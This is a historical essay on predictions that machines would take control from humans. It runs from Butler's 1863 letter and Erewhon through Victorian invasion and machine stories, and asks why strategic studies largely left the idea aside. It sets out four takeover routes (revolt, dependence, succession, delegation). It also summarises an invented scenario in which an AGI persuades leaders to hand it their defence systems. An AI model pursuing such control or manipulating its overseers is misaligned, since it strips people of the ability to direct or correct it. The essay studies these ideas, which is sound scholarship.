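# Predictions that machines would take control from humans, and their place outside strategic studies

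## What machine takeover means and what strategic studies covers

Machine takeover means that effective control over human affairs passes from people to machines. Writers have predicted it since the early industrial age. In June 1863 Samuel Butler wrote in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand, that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". In *The Singleton Paradox*, the military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2023) reported that killer robots "get chuckles from the military audience", which then moves on to more immediate business. He complained that the armed forces had no serious debate about machines able to run whole defence departments better than people can. Whether his complaint holds for the two centuries since the 1820s depends on what counts as takeover, what strategists take their subject to be, and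 what counts as leaving something out.

### Four routes to takeover

The definition depends on control, which can pass to machines without anyone dying. Butler's machines keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and treat them well. A dictator who rules through machines has not lost control to them as long as he can still direct them or switch them off, and a factory that replaces its workers with machines has not brought about a takeover either. A takeover can also occur when control passes to many systems, none of which governs the whole.

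Four routes recur in the predictions:

- *Revolt* is takeover by force: machines turn on their makers. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) the robots destroy the human race except for one survivor.
- *Dependence* is takeover without force: people come to rely on machines they can no longer do without or direct. The computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tell of companies that automate their management one after another, until nobody can safely shut down the firms that meet everyone's basic needs.
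- *Succession* is takeover by evolution: machines improve until they replace humans as the dominant kind of being. Butler asked what creature would follow man and answered that people were already building it.
- *Delegation* means deliberately handing decisions, above all military ones, to machines that may then act against their owners' wishes. A writer named Cade argued in 1966 that any nation with a superhuman thinking machine would let it decide national policy, and would thereby surrender the country to its judgment. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments that he posted online as "lukeprog", quotes the passage at length.

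These categories are a working tool for this history, and none of these writers used them. Many texts fit more than one category. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm end up interfering in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists, so dependence ends in force. Delegation can likewise end in revolt if the machine that receives the weapons uses them on its owners. A workable rule is to classify a text by the step at which humans first lose control, which puts Williamson's story under dependence.

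Critch and Russell instead sort the risks by accountability. They first ask whether a unified group is answerable for the technology. If there is none, the harm comes from diffused responsibility, as in their story of the automated companies. If there is one, they ask whether its members expected a large effect on society, whether they foresaw a serious risk, whether they meant harm, and whether they acted for a state. The answers give six types of risk. They admit that risks could be sorted exhaustively in many other ways, even by whether the day of the month is a prime number, and that a sorting is worthwhile only if it reveals new risks or points to useful remedies.

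Their scheme suits a regulator who wants to know where to intervene, while the four routes suit a historian of strategic thought because they differ in how much they resemble war. Delegation starts with a government's decision about its own forces. Revolt at least involves violence and two sides. Dependence and succession can happen without an attack, an enemy or any event that can be dated. Someone who studies armed force would encounter delegation in their ordinary work, but might never have a professional reason to think about succession.

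### Satire, utopia, story and forecast

Machine takeover appears in satire, utopian and dystopian writing, science fiction and forecasts, and each involves a different sort of belief. Satirists want readers to recognise something about the present, such as a foolish habit or a fashionable theory that leads somewhere absurd, and they can succeed even if their machines are impossible. Utopian and dystopian writers describe a whole society and invite readers to judge whether it would be good to live in, without necessarily believing that anyone will build it. Science fiction readers accept a premise for the length of the story, such as that robots can think, and expect the writer to stay consistent with it. Only forecasters claim that takeover will happen, or probably will, so only a forecast can fail simply because it doesn't.

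One text can fit more than one of these descriptions, because the same words often support several kinds of claim. Satire is even harder to classify, because a satirist pretends to believe a bad argument, and the argument may turn out to be better than he thought.

Readers disagree widely about how to classify Butler's letter. It has no plot or characters. Butler wrote it in the style of a work of natural history, included a joke about breeding steam engines, and ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed. Muehlhauser lists it in his timeline as a statement of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. His extracts omit the joke and the machines' kindly rule, so they read as a plain warning. Critch and Russell count the letter as fiction. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on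 existential risk from AI, groups it with *Frankenstein* and Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics as an expression of the fear that creations will turn on their makers, although Butler's machines do not turn on anybody. The online *Timeline of AI safety* summarizes everything before 1950 as "fictional portrayals only".

That last label is wrong for a letter to a newspaper, and the mistake matters because an analyst who takes a text for fiction can easily justify not answering it. Zweibelson (2023) expected critics to dismiss his own argument in this way in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*.

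Where a text appears also affects how people read it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article for the Marine Corps University Press, opens with an invented chronicle about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. In May 2030 an American AGI persuades the country's leaders to give it all their defence systems, a Chinese AGI responds within twelve hours, and together they wreck the advanced technology on which civilisation depends. Readers would take this as a story in a science fiction magazine, but here it introduces an appeal to military leaders and policymakers, so it serves as a forecast even though nobody has to believe its made-up details.

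### What strategic studies covers

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* was published posthumously in 1832, described war as the continuation of policy by other means. On this view, war is one of the instruments a government may use to get what it wants, and there is no obvious reason to ask whether the instrument might have aims of its own. Zweibelson also describes war up to now as something humans design and control, but he does so to ask how long that will last.

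Strategic studies is the academic and policy field that took up this view of war. In *The Renaissance of Security Studies*, the political scientist Stephen Walt (1991) gave a much-quoted definition of the field as the study of "the threat, use, and control of military force". Walt called it security studies, but this report uses the name strategic studies. Scholars in the field assume that conflict between states is always possible. They ask what makes the use of force more likely, what force does to people and societies, and which policies states adopt to prepare for, prevent or fight wars. They also study diplomacy, arms control and crisis management because these affect the likelihood of war. Walt added that they concentrate on things national leaders can deliberately change, such as military doctrine or the size of an arsenal, and leave aside broad conditions that no leader can adjust,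 such as the number of great powers.

Walt also argued against widening the field. Some of his colleagues wanted "security" to include poverty, AIDS, drug abuse and environmental damage. Walt agreed that these were real dangers, but thought that including them would rob the field of its intellectual coherence and do nothing to solve them.

Walt's definition covers delegation, since who or what commands a weapon is a question about the control of force. Revolt fits awkwardly because it involves fighting, but the opponent is not a state. Dependence and succession fall outside the definition, as do pollution and disease. A strategist who accepted it could therefore leave Butler out without finding him ridiculous.

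The boundary of strategic studies was never fixed, as Walt conceded. Richard Betts (1997) described strategic analysis as combining political, economic and military judgment, and warned that decisions on the use of force would be irresponsible without it. David Baldwin (1996) argued that the study of national security had in many ways become narrower and more rigid during the Cold War than before. If he is right, a definition like Walt's reflects the priorities of one period, which may also explain why it omits machines.

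Strategic studies is a young field. According to Walt, before the Second World War strategy interested mainly professional soldiers, and the scholars who wrote about military matters were mostly historians. Civilians entered military planning in large numbers during that war. Their central problem then became how a state could use nuclear weapons as instruments of policy when any nuclear exchange might ruin it. Much of the best early work came from think tanks, above all the RAND Corporation, which had close ties to the US Defense Department. Walt calls the years from 1955 to 1965 the field's Golden Age.

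The early strategists included physicists, mathematicians, economists and psychologists as well as political scientists, so a lack of technical training cannot by itself explain any neglect of thinking machines. They were also used to reasoning about events without precedent. Apart from the bombing of Japan, they had no record of nuclear war to learn from, and they relied on deduction, often with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. However, Walt observes that deterrence theorists took for granted a hostile aggressor, the Soviet Union, and asked how to make threats against it credible.

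Baldwin objects to the idea that nothing came before. Scholars between the wars studied the causes and prevention of war closely, but they looked to international law, arbitration and disarmament more than to military force. Even so, it is hard to say that strategic studies excluded predictions of machine takeover for most of the period before 1945, because the field hardly existed. The people to examine for those years are general staffs, military historians and the interwar scholars Baldwin refers to.

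Security analysis, the wider work of think tanks, militaries and governments in identifying and ranking threats, overlaps with strategic studies but follows looser rules. Walt distinguished scholarship from the work of consultants and contractor-funded institutes, much of which he considered propaganda. A government office can list a pandemic or a solar storm as a threat without asking whether it belongs to an academic discipline. It could have listed machine takeover too, so the record of security analysis needs a separate check.

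### Three meanings of exclusion

The claim that strategists excluded machine takeover can mean that they never discussed it, that they discussed it and dismissed it, or that they discussed it under another name. People who make this claim seldom specify which they mean, and evidence for one version can count against another. For example, evidence that strategists laughed at the idea would suggest that they dismissed it, but would also show that they had discussed it.

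Silence is the hardest of the three to establish. It would take a long search through the field's journals, textbooks and declassified papers that found nothing where one might expect something. A single serious study would disprove the claim that the field was completely silent, leaving only the questions of how rare such studies were and whether anyone read them. The search could also miss relevant work. Part of the material is classified, as Walt points out, and a strategist who worried in 1960 about computers in command of missiles is unlikely to have used the word "takeover".

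Dismissal leaves better evidence, because named people considered the idea and rejected it. Their reasons matter. If a strategist wrote that thinking machines were a century away but Soviet missiles were not, we can check that judgment about priorities, and it may have been sound. We can't check the reasoning of a strategist who only chuckled. Zweibelson's evidence is of this second kind of dismissal, and it comes from one observer of Western, mostly American, military audiences. He also regards much of the panic about robot overlords as irrational and traces it to popular culture, so even he does not think that every dismissal was a mistake.

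If strategic studies discusses machine takeover under another name, the most likely one is "accident". An accidental war starts through error, malfunction or false alarm, not by decision. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, used this vocabulary in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He asked what an AI would have done in the place of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of five incoming American missiles to be a fault in the system. Scharre's larger worry is a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat outpaces human understanding and machines replace people in much of the military. He approaches this delegation to machines through the example of a false alarm. A commentator in Consortium News similarly imagines JADC2, an automated American command system, ordering strikes on China and then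 choosing to use tactical nuclear weapons. He connects this scenario with the accidental or unintended nuclear war that has long troubled arms-control analysts. One opinion piece is thin evidence of what those analysts wrote, but it shows how machine takeover and accidental war can share a label.

An accident is still different from a takeover. After a malfunction, the owners of a machine want to repair it and usually can. In a takeover, the machine may be working exactly as its builders intended, but people have lost the means to correct it. To count as having discussed takeover under another name, a strategist should therefore have described a machine that acts against its owners' wishes and considered whether they could regain control. Mentioning computers and war in the same paragraph is not enough. An analyst who discusses only false alarms and better sensors has covered just the beginning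 of delegation.

The answer may also vary by route and by decade. Strategists may have discussed delegation as a kind of accident in years when none of them mentioned succession. The answer may vary by language too, since most of the sources in this history are in English, with Čapek's Czech play among the few exceptions. Soviet planners had their own missiles and computers, and what they and their Chinese and French counterparts wrote about machines in command could look quite different. Any gaps found here are therefore gaps in the work of English-speaking strategists, mainly American and British ones.

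## Early industrial warnings, from the 1820s to Erewhon

The first British protests against industrial machinery concerned work and wages. Between 1811 and 1816 textile workers in the Midlands and the North smashed stocking frames, shearing frames and power looms, and signed their threats in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Taylor and Dorin (2018) note in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* that labour conditions were the Luddites' driving concern. The Luddites accused employers of using the new frames to cut pay and turn out shoddy goods, and they often spared the frames of masters who paid the old rates. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812. The government sent about 12,000 troops to guard the machines against the Luddites. The historian Eric Hobsbawm later pointed out that this force was larger than the army Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808.

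"Signs of the Times", an essay by the Scottish writer Thomas Carlyle printed in the Edinburgh Review in 1829, called the period the Age of Machinery. Carlyle wrote that machines were pushing artisans out of their trades and that the new wealth was widening the gap between rich and poor. His main complaint, however, was that people had come to treat politics, education and religion as mechanisms that would run well once somebody arranged the parts correctly. "Men are grown mechanical in head and in heart, as well as in hand," he wrote. Near the end he hoped that mechanism would stop being a hard taskmaster and become a servant. He meant a way of thinking, which people could give up while keeping their machines, so the passage does not predict a machine takeover, although its language resembles such a prediction.

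John Adolphus Etzler, a German-born inventor who had emigrated to the United States, expected only good from machines. In *The Paradise within the Reach of All Men* (1833), he promised that within ten years wind, waves, tides and sunlight could drive enough machinery to supply everybody with everything they wanted, almost without labour. *Etzler, Frigyes Karinthy, Fred Stahl, and Others in the Early History* (2024), a supplement to the history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, includes him. Henry David Thoreau reviewed Etzler's book in 1843 and complained that Etzler wanted to reform the world before people had reformed themselves. His objection was moral, and he did not fear that people would lose control of the machines.

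Benjamin Disraeli, a novelist and member of Parliament who later became prime minister, came nearer to the subject in *Coningsby* (1844). His narrator, describing industrial Manchester, asks why a machine should not be called alive when it breathes, moves and has a voice. He is struck most by "machines making machines", which he calls "a spectacle that fills the mind with curious, and even awful, speculation". Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, take the passage as a sign of growing anxiety. Some decades earlier the theologian William Paley had imagined a watch that could produce other watches, and by the 1840s the idea no longer seemed so far-fetched. Disraeli did not say what the awful speculation was. Mary Shelley had gone further in *Frankenstein* (1818), though her creature is made of flesh. Its inventor abandons his work on a mate for it because their children might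 endanger the human species.

None of these writers claimed that machines would rule. They did not explain why machines would keep improving until they overtook people. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) offered a model for such an explanation. In July 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray, a friend of Darwin's, used boats to explain the theory to readers of The Atlantic. He compared variation to the changes owners make when they give an old boat a new rig or rudder. "If boats could engender", they would pass these changes to their offspring, the best sorts for each use would survive, and the first boat would give rise to skiffs, sloops and other species. Gray meant the comparison only to make natural selection easy to understand. Three years later Samuel Butler reversed it, using Darwin's theory to explain how machines develop.

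### Butler's letter of 1863

Butler (1835–1902) sailed for New Zealand in October 1859, after refusing to follow his father into the Church. He ran sheep at Mesopotamia Station and read Darwin soon after he arrived. In December 1862 he published a dialogue defending the *Origin*. R. A. Streatfeild reprinted it in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), along with a note in which Darwin recommended it to an editor for its "clear and accurate" view of his theory. Butler therefore understood natural selection before he applied it to machines. The dialogue also contains a form of argument that he would use again, in which anyone who grants that creatures compete and that small variations pass to their offspring must accept Darwin's conclusions unless he can show that variation has a limit.

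Butler's letter in The Press of 13 June 1863, signed "Cellarius", begins with the pace of mechanical improvement. He compared the lever, which he treated as the ancestor of all machinery, with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, and concluded that machines had advanced far faster than animals or plants. He argued that machines were a new kingdom, following the mineral, vegetable and animal kingdoms, and that his contemporaries had seen only its prehistoric forms.

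Butler then looked in machines for the signs of descent that a naturalist would expect. He compared the shrinking of clocks into watches to the history of the lowest vertebrates, some of which had once been far larger than their living relatives, and suggested that clocks might one day die out. A friend who read the manuscript asked for an example of a rudimentary organ in a machine. Butler pointed to the little knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe, which was left over from a broad flat base that had once kept the hot bowl off the table. In his account, usefulness took the place of natural selection, because people keep and copy the machines that serve them.

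Butler next wrote that engineers were giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for them what intellect had done for the human race. He gave no example, but a reader in 1863 might have thought of the governor on a steam engine, a pair of spinning weights that closes the valve when the engine runs too fast and opens it when the engine slows. He then described machines that would surpass people in power and self-control and be free from jealousy, avarice and guilt. His list of the human miseries they would escape comes partly from Hamlet.

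People would then become domestic animals. Butler thought they would live comfortably because the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and bring their young into the world. If all the animals in Britain died and foreign trade stopped, he argued, many people would starve, and machines would fare as badly or worse without people.

This guarantee holds only until machines develop reproductive organs of their own. Butler observed that people were working to supply these organs because it was in their own interest, and that machinery already helped to make machinery. He joked that the courtship of steam engines was still remote, and he did not ask how machines would treat people they no longer needed.

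Butler closed by calling for war on the machines. More men spent their lives tending machines every day, he argued, so machine supremacy was only a matter of time, and every machine should be destroyed without mercy. If this was impossible, he wrote, that proved human servitude had already begun. The word "war" might have interested soldiers, but Butler described no military campaign or opposing force, and only the machines' human owners could have resisted their destruction.

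### Machines as limbs

Butler soon argued against himself. He sent "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly "drunken night thoughts") from London, and The Press printed it on 29 July 1865. In it he claimed to be writing under the influence of a late glass of whisky. He said it was a mistake to treat machines as creatures and to expect "their final triumph over mankind", as an earlier correspondent, Butler himself, had done.

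He now described machines as limbs that people add to their bodies. The process began when an ape first carried a stick, which later served as a weapon and a lever. The hand then enlarged the mind by giving it more things to handle and compare. A nineteenth-century Englishman's umbrella, watch and spectacles were extra organs, and his pocket-book held part of his memory. A railway train was a foot that five hundred people could own at once. People inherited such limbs through the society they were born into, and the limbs changed them.

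In this version, people who own machines gain power over people who do not. Butler argued that the most important varieties of the human race were now the rich and the poor, because a rich man could attach a steamship to himself whenever he liked. He measured rich men in horsepower and called the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world had yet seen. The passage is comic, but it offers a serious alternative to the letter of 1863. Machines may only appear to be gaining power while their owners are the ones gaining it, in which case machines have not taken control.

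Butler evidently returned to the idea of machines as a rival species after he had described them as limbs. In July 1865 The Reasoner, a London paper, published his "The Mechanical Creation", an enlarged version of the first letter. It came out four weeks before "Lucubratio Ebria", but according to *Babbage Meets Darwin* he wrote it afterwards. In the 1901 *Preface to the Revised Edition*, as Standard Ebooks prints it, he recalled that the second article, on machines as limbs, had led him to the theory of heredity in *Life and Habit*, which he still thought quite sound, but he made no such claim for the takeover argument.

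### The Book of the Machines

Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* uses both views. A traveller crosses a mountain range and finds a country that has abolished its advanced machinery. The inhabitants imprison him for a time, partly because he carries a watch. He later translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded their ancestors to give up the machinery, and his translation fills three chapters. The treatise's author, an Erewhonian professor, makes several arguments that Butler's 1863 letter did not.

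The professor in *Erewhon* answers the objection that machines have no reproductive organs. Red clover has a reproductive system, he argues, even though it needs a bumblebee to pollinate it, and most ants in a colony never breed. He says a complicated machine is more like "a city or society" than a single animal, and that almost every machine already comes from other machines working together. If a factory full of tools and workmen turns out engines, then engines reproduce without mating, and the workmen are part of the process, as the bee is part of the clover's.

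The professor also explains why people go on improving machines that may harm them. Animals progress by struggling with one another. Machines cannot struggle, so people do it for them, and anyone who fails to adopt good machines and scrap bad ones loses ground to his competitors, becomes uncomfortable and may even die. In this way machines have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". Taylor and Dorin describe this as joint evolution driven by market economics, in which machines live as parasites on their designers. Butler's machines have no plan, and their owners, each acting sensibly for himself, together produce an outcome that none of them chose.

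As a result, people grow more dependent on machines. The professor concludes that if they suddenly lost every machine and all knowledge of mechanics, they would be extinct in six weeks. He also fears that machines will weaken people, because selection no longer favours strength once machines make the strong and the weak equally capable. The human body might then become "purely rudimentary", like the knob on the pipe. He fears the speed at which machines are turning into something else, rather than any existing machine, and he wants people to act while they still can.

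In Erewhon the people do act, agreeing to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Another writer defends machines as extra limbs, much as Butler had in 1865, but loses the argument. A civil war between machinists and anti-machinists is said to have halved the population before the anti-machinists won. This war is the closest Butler came to a subject for students of war, and both sides are human. The victors could enforce the ban because mountains hid Erewhon from the rest of the world. Butler did not discuss how a country with armed neighbours would have faced the professor's problem of competition again, with rival states in place of rival manufacturers.

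### What the argument requires

Much of Butler's argument would hold even if no machine ever became conscious. People improve machines for profit, growing numbers of them serve machines for wages, and anyone who stops loses out to competitors. Human self-interest is enough to drive this process, which makes people dependent on machines whether or not the machines are conscious.

The idea that machines will *rule* requires more, because a ruler has aims and acts on them. The serene minds in the 1863 letter, free of envy and regret, would require an inner life, and they are also the letter's most openly comic part. The machines' kindness is an intermediate case. Butler made it sound like prudence, but selection could produce the same result without any thought, because few people would buy a machine that regularly killed its operators, and it would have no successors.

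In *Erewhon* the professor argues that machines may become conscious. He reasons that conscious people evolved from ancestors with little or no consciousness, so the lack of consciousness in present machines does not rule it out in their descendants. This answers the claim that machine consciousness is impossible, but it does little to show that machine consciousness is likely, since the same argument applies to any unconscious thing that changes over time.

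The comparison with natural selection also only partly fits. Darwin's theory needs variation, inheritance and differences in survival, and machines have some version of each. Inventors alter designs, workshops copy them and customers abandon the worse ones. But people make the alterations on purpose and decide which to keep, so breeding sheep and dogs is a better comparison. Butler partly admitted this in his footnote on the tobacco pipe, which says that "human selection" works faster than natural selection and makes more mistakes. In 1910, an editorial in Century Path, an American Theosophical newsletter, argued explicitly that technology does not evolve as organisms do, because it needs conscious human selection.

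The objection weakens Butler's argument more than he seems to have noticed. Centuries of selection for usefulness made dogs obedient, so if "subservience to the use of man" shapes machines, we should expect better servants. To argue that machines would become masters, Butler needed either a kind of usefulness that weakens human direction or breeders who are not free to choose. Self-regulation may be that kind of usefulness, because owners value machines that need less attention. In *Erewhon*, the market takes away the breeders' freedom to choose. With these additions, the argument no longer depends on an analogy with Darwin. I think that makes it stronger, though much less certain than Butler's "simply a question of time".

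Butler's closing argument fails on its own terms. People's inability to give up machines shows that they depend on them, but in the same letter Butler explained that the British depended on their animals, and he never doubted that the British ruled the animals. Even when each side depends on the other, the side in charge is the one that can still direct and select the other, and in 1863 that was plainly people.

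### Marshall's learning machine

While Butler was rewriting his letter in London, Alfred Marshall (1842–1924), a young Cambridge mathematician who later helped found neoclassical economics, worked out how a machine might learn. In about 1867 he read a paper called "Ye Machine" to the Grote Club, a small university discussion society whose members included the philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the logician John Venn. He wanted to know how much of the mind a purely mechanical account could explain, and he drew on recent psychology, Herbert Spencer's writings on evolution and Charles Babbage's calculating engines.

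Marshall's machine has sensors, moving parts and a brain made of wheels. When two wheels turn at the same time, the machine links them with a loose band. If one of them turns again, the band tends to pull the other round, and each repetition tightens the band. The machine learns to connect things that have occurred together, which *Babbage Meets Darwin* identifies as a form of associative learning. It also learns from the good or bad results of its actions. A second layer of wheels, which Marshall called the Cerebrum, lets it run through a sequence of future events before it acts. He thought a machine built this way could learn language, arithmetic and geometry.

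Marshall then supposed that the machine could make others like itself. The copies would vary slightly by accident, those that best supplied themselves with fuel would last longest, and natural selection would be "in full operation". No human breeder chooses among them, so the objection to Butler's analogy does not apply. A very powerful machine might even find laws of nature that people had missed and "set to work to dig for its own coal". Butler's machines had to be kind to people because they relied on them for fuel and reproduction, but Marshall's could manage both without human help.

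Yet Marshall did not predict a takeover. He suggested that selection might give such machines sympathy and moral character, and he treated the device as a thought experiment about the mind. He also separated self-consciousness from what mechanism could explain. This makes his paper a useful check on Butler, because it describes learning, planning and reproduction without any claim that the machine is aware of itself. Few people could have drawn a warning from the paper, since it remained unpublished until the historian Tiziano Raffaelli published it in 1994.

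### How readers took Erewhon

Butler's *Erewhon*, by contrast, appeared anonymously at the end of March 1872 and sold out its first edition in about three weeks. Butler attributed the sales to favourable reviews in the Pall Mall Gazette and the Spectator. Many readers also took the book for a sequel to *The Coming Race* (1871), a popular novel by Edward Bulwer-Lytton, and sales reportedly fell by 90 per cent when Butler was named as the author in May.

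Some reviewers thought the machine chapters mocked Darwin, discrediting his reasoning by applying it to steam engines and reaching a ridiculous result. Butler denied this in a letter to Darwin, which the Darwin Correspondence Project lists as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*. He called the takeover of the human race by machines an "obviously absurd theory". He explained that he had first developed it "for mere fun" and had put it into the novel to show how easily a clever writer can make an absurd proposition plausible.

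Samuel Butler's real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), by Bishop Joseph Butler. The bishop had compared God's government in the Bible with the order visible in nature, and argued from the likeness that both came from the same author. Samuel Butler didn't explain this in the novel because he thought the book already contained as much heresy as it could bear, and because an explanation would spoil the joke. He visited the Darwins on 19 May, and in *From Samuel Butler 30 May 1872* he assured Darwin that the new preface made clear that he had "intended no villainy by the machines". In that preface, the *Preface to Second Edition*, which Standard Ebooks reprints, he denies wanting to laugh at Darwin and hints that another book, which he doesn't name, is the natural target of a "specious misuse of analogy".

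Butler's denial about Darwin is credible. He had defended the *Origin* in print ten years earlier, and in 1865 he had told Darwin how much it fascinated him. His dismissal of the takeover theory deserves a little more caution, because he was writing to a man he admired and feared he had offended, and he had worked on the theory, on and off, for nine years. *Babbage Meets Darwin* goes too far in assuming that the professor's words represent Butler's own thinking, because Butler says the opposite in his letter of 11 May. He most likely enjoyed the argument, took trouble over it and did not believe its conclusion.

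Butler and his reviewers disagreed about whether the chapters ridiculed Darwin, by deriving a machine takeover from his theory, or the bishop, by using his method to defend one. Either joke works only if the reader already finds the takeover absurd, and that shared assumption matters more for the later history than the quarrel. The dispute was about biology and religion, and it gave nobody a reason to ask whether the professor might be right about machines.

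George Eliot and E. M. Forster both wrote fiction that took up Samuel Butler's theme of machines taking control from humans. The mathematician Alan Turing referred to Butler in 1951 when he considered where thinking machines might lead. In December 1935 The Press reprinted Butler's letter signed "Cellarius" and called it his most notable contribution to the paper.

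## Invasion stories and machine stories, 1871 to 1914

In May 1871, ten months before *Erewhon*, Blackwood's Magazine printed an anonymous story, *The Battle of Dorking*. In it an old volunteer tells his grandchildren how Britain lost a war fifty years earlier. When war breaks out with a German-speaking power, the government has neglected the army and sent much of the fleet abroad. The enemy's secret weapons quickly destroy what is left of the navy. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the story identifies these weapons as its "fatal engines". Enemy troops land in Sussex, break through a line of regulars and volunteers on the hills near Dorking, in Surrey, and march on London. The victors dismantle the empire and live off British taxes.

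Chesney's story set the pattern for the invasion story, in which a foreign state attacks the reader's country in a future war. Hundreds of such stories appeared before 1914. In the same years a few writers published stories about machines that kill, replace or weaken their makers. Soldiers and politicians argued over Chesney's story for years, but no comparable argument about the machine stories is known.

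### The Battle of Dorking and its readers

The author, George Tomkyns Chesney (1830–1895), was an army engineer who had been severely wounded in the assault on Delhi during the Indian Rebellion of 1857. He later ran an engineering school in Calcutta and wrote a book on the government of India, and in 1871 he became head of a new engineering college near Staines, west of London. Kirkwood (2012) reports in *The Impact of Fiction on Public Debate in Late Victorian Britain* that Chesney called his story "propaganda for improved defence".

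Blackwood's reprinted the May issue seven times. A sixpenny booklet of the story sold more than 80,000 copies in June and another 30,000 in July, and by the end of the year it had been translated into six languages. Other writers rushed out replies. The Riddle of the Sands' *1871, Reactions to The Battle of Dorking* lists sequels, satires, a German view of the battle and explanations of why it could not have happened as Chesney told it.

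William Gladstone, the Liberal prime minister, was trying to hold down military spending. In a speech to working men at Whitby that September, he said that he would not have minded the story if the British could have kept it to themselves. He said it made them look ridiculous abroad and led to "the spending of more and more of your money" at home. He warned his audience against alarmism.

The quarrel soon turned to details. In January 1872 the Liberal MP William Harcourt wrote to The Times that no great power or combination of powers could invade Britain. He later added that he was more afraid of a hansom cab than of a German. One correspondent replied that in 1805 a French admiral had lured Nelson's fleet across the Atlantic and left the Channel open for almost three weeks. In May Harcourt lectured at the Royal United Service Institution (RUSI), the main discussion society for British officers,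 and claimed that the British and French had needed 680 ships to carry their armies to the Crimea in 1854. A captain in the Royal Engineers found fewer than a quarter of that number in the official report, and by June Harcourt was using his opponents' figures. Chesney's elder brother Charles, a military historian, listed what Harcourt's theory required: the fleet had to have its crews, stay together and be in the right place, with a complete army waiting behind it in case it failed.

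I. F. Clarke's *Voices Prophesying War* (1966), the standard history of these stories, credits Chesney's story with making imaginary wars a regular tool in arguments about national defence. The story's effect on policy is harder to establish. Kirkwood traces the army's manoeuvres of September 1871, which involved almost 33,000 men in the same part of southern England, to Chesney's story, but Prussia had just beaten France, which gave the army reason enough to practise. Kirkwood also points to thirteen forts that the government completed around London by 1903, three of them overlooking Chesney's battlefield, but he concedes that nobody can show a direct link between the story and the forts. The literary scholar A. Michael Matin, who has argued that such fiction mattered, admits that its effects on policy remain largely a matter of speculation. Melby (2019), in *Empire and Nation in British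 Future-War and Invasion-Scare Fiction, 1871–1914*, quotes this admission and argues that many readers simply enjoyed the stories as entertainment.

Morgan-Owen (2022), in *Scares, panics, and strategy*, found that some observers before 1914 blamed the constant talk of invasion for committing Britain to passive defence at the expense of deterrence and attack.

The label "fiction" made it easier for Chesney, a serving officer, to be heard, and the story did his career no harm. He rose to general and entered Parliament as a Conservative, and in 1898 the RUSI established a gold medal in his name. By contrast, Charles Macgregor, the head of military intelligence in India, lost his post after he published a factual study in 1884 in which he complained that Britain was unprepared for a Russian attack on India. Kirkwood thinks fiction gave Chesney some cover, because he could deny trying to sway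 civilian decisions.

Officers went on writing such stories. George Sydenham Clarke, a defence expert who later became secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, published an imaginary naval war under a pseudonym in 1891. The journalist William Le Queux wrote *The Invasion of 1910* for the Daily Mail in 1906 and claimed sales of a million copies, though he is the only source for that figure. By 1909 the genre was familiar enough for P. G. Wodehouse to write a comic novel in which nine armies land in England at once and leave "barely standing room". 1914-1918-online's *Imagined War* (2025) quotes the passage. In the same year Guy du Maurier's invasion play *An Englishman's Home* became linked with a recruiting drive for the Territorial Force, the new reserve army. But *Rethinking British Militarism before the First World War* reports that audiences reacted with bemusement and criticism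 as much as with military fervour.

### Four stories about machines

Blackwood, which published the most famous invasion story, also published a machine story in George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). In the chapter "Shadows of the Coming Race", the narrator admires a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones. His friend Trost expects such devices to free people for better work. The narrator suspects that they will instead put people out of work, until human bodies and minds decline. In his scenario, the machines meanwhile learn to feed, repair and reproduce themselves, and eventually replace the human race.

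Eliot's machines succeed humans, as in Butler's letter, but they lack the serene minds that Butler gave his. Her narrator argues that consciousness may be a noise that accompanies human work and slows it down. The machines he imagines carry out operations as intricate as human speech without feeling anything. Butler's argument allowed that machines could displace people without having an inner life, and Eliot states this openly.

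Eliot then withdraws the argument. When Trost objects to the premises, the narrator answers that they are floating about in the air like germs and that nobody really believes them. A strategist who read to the last page would therefore have found Eliot herself giving a reason to ignore the chapter. Butler complained that she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*, although Taylor and Dorin consider the story more complicated.

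W. Grove's *The Wreck of a World* (1889) depicts the clearest machine revolt of the four. In the novel, set in the mid-twentieth century, engines begin to reproduce, turn on people and force the survivors to flee. Grove had already published a novel about a locomotive that comes to life. Neither book had much impact, and bibliographers know almost nothing about the author.

Ambrose Bierce published "Moxon's Master" in the San Francisco Examiner in April 1899. The inventor Moxon tries to persuade the narrator that machines think. He argues that a climbing plant moves towards a stake it cannot see, that crystals arrange themselves in regular forms, and that Herbert Spencer's definition of life would cover a working machine. The narrator returns that night and sees Moxon playing chess against an automaton. Moxon checkmates it, and it strangles him. Bierce leaves some doubt about what the narrator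 saw.

The automaton revolts and kills one man, but it does not take control of anything, so the story barely counts as a prediction of takeover. Bierce is still an important case because he knew war better than most of the invasion writers did, yet he did not put his thinking machine in an army. He had fought for the Union at Shiloh and Chickamauga, and was shot in the head in 1864.

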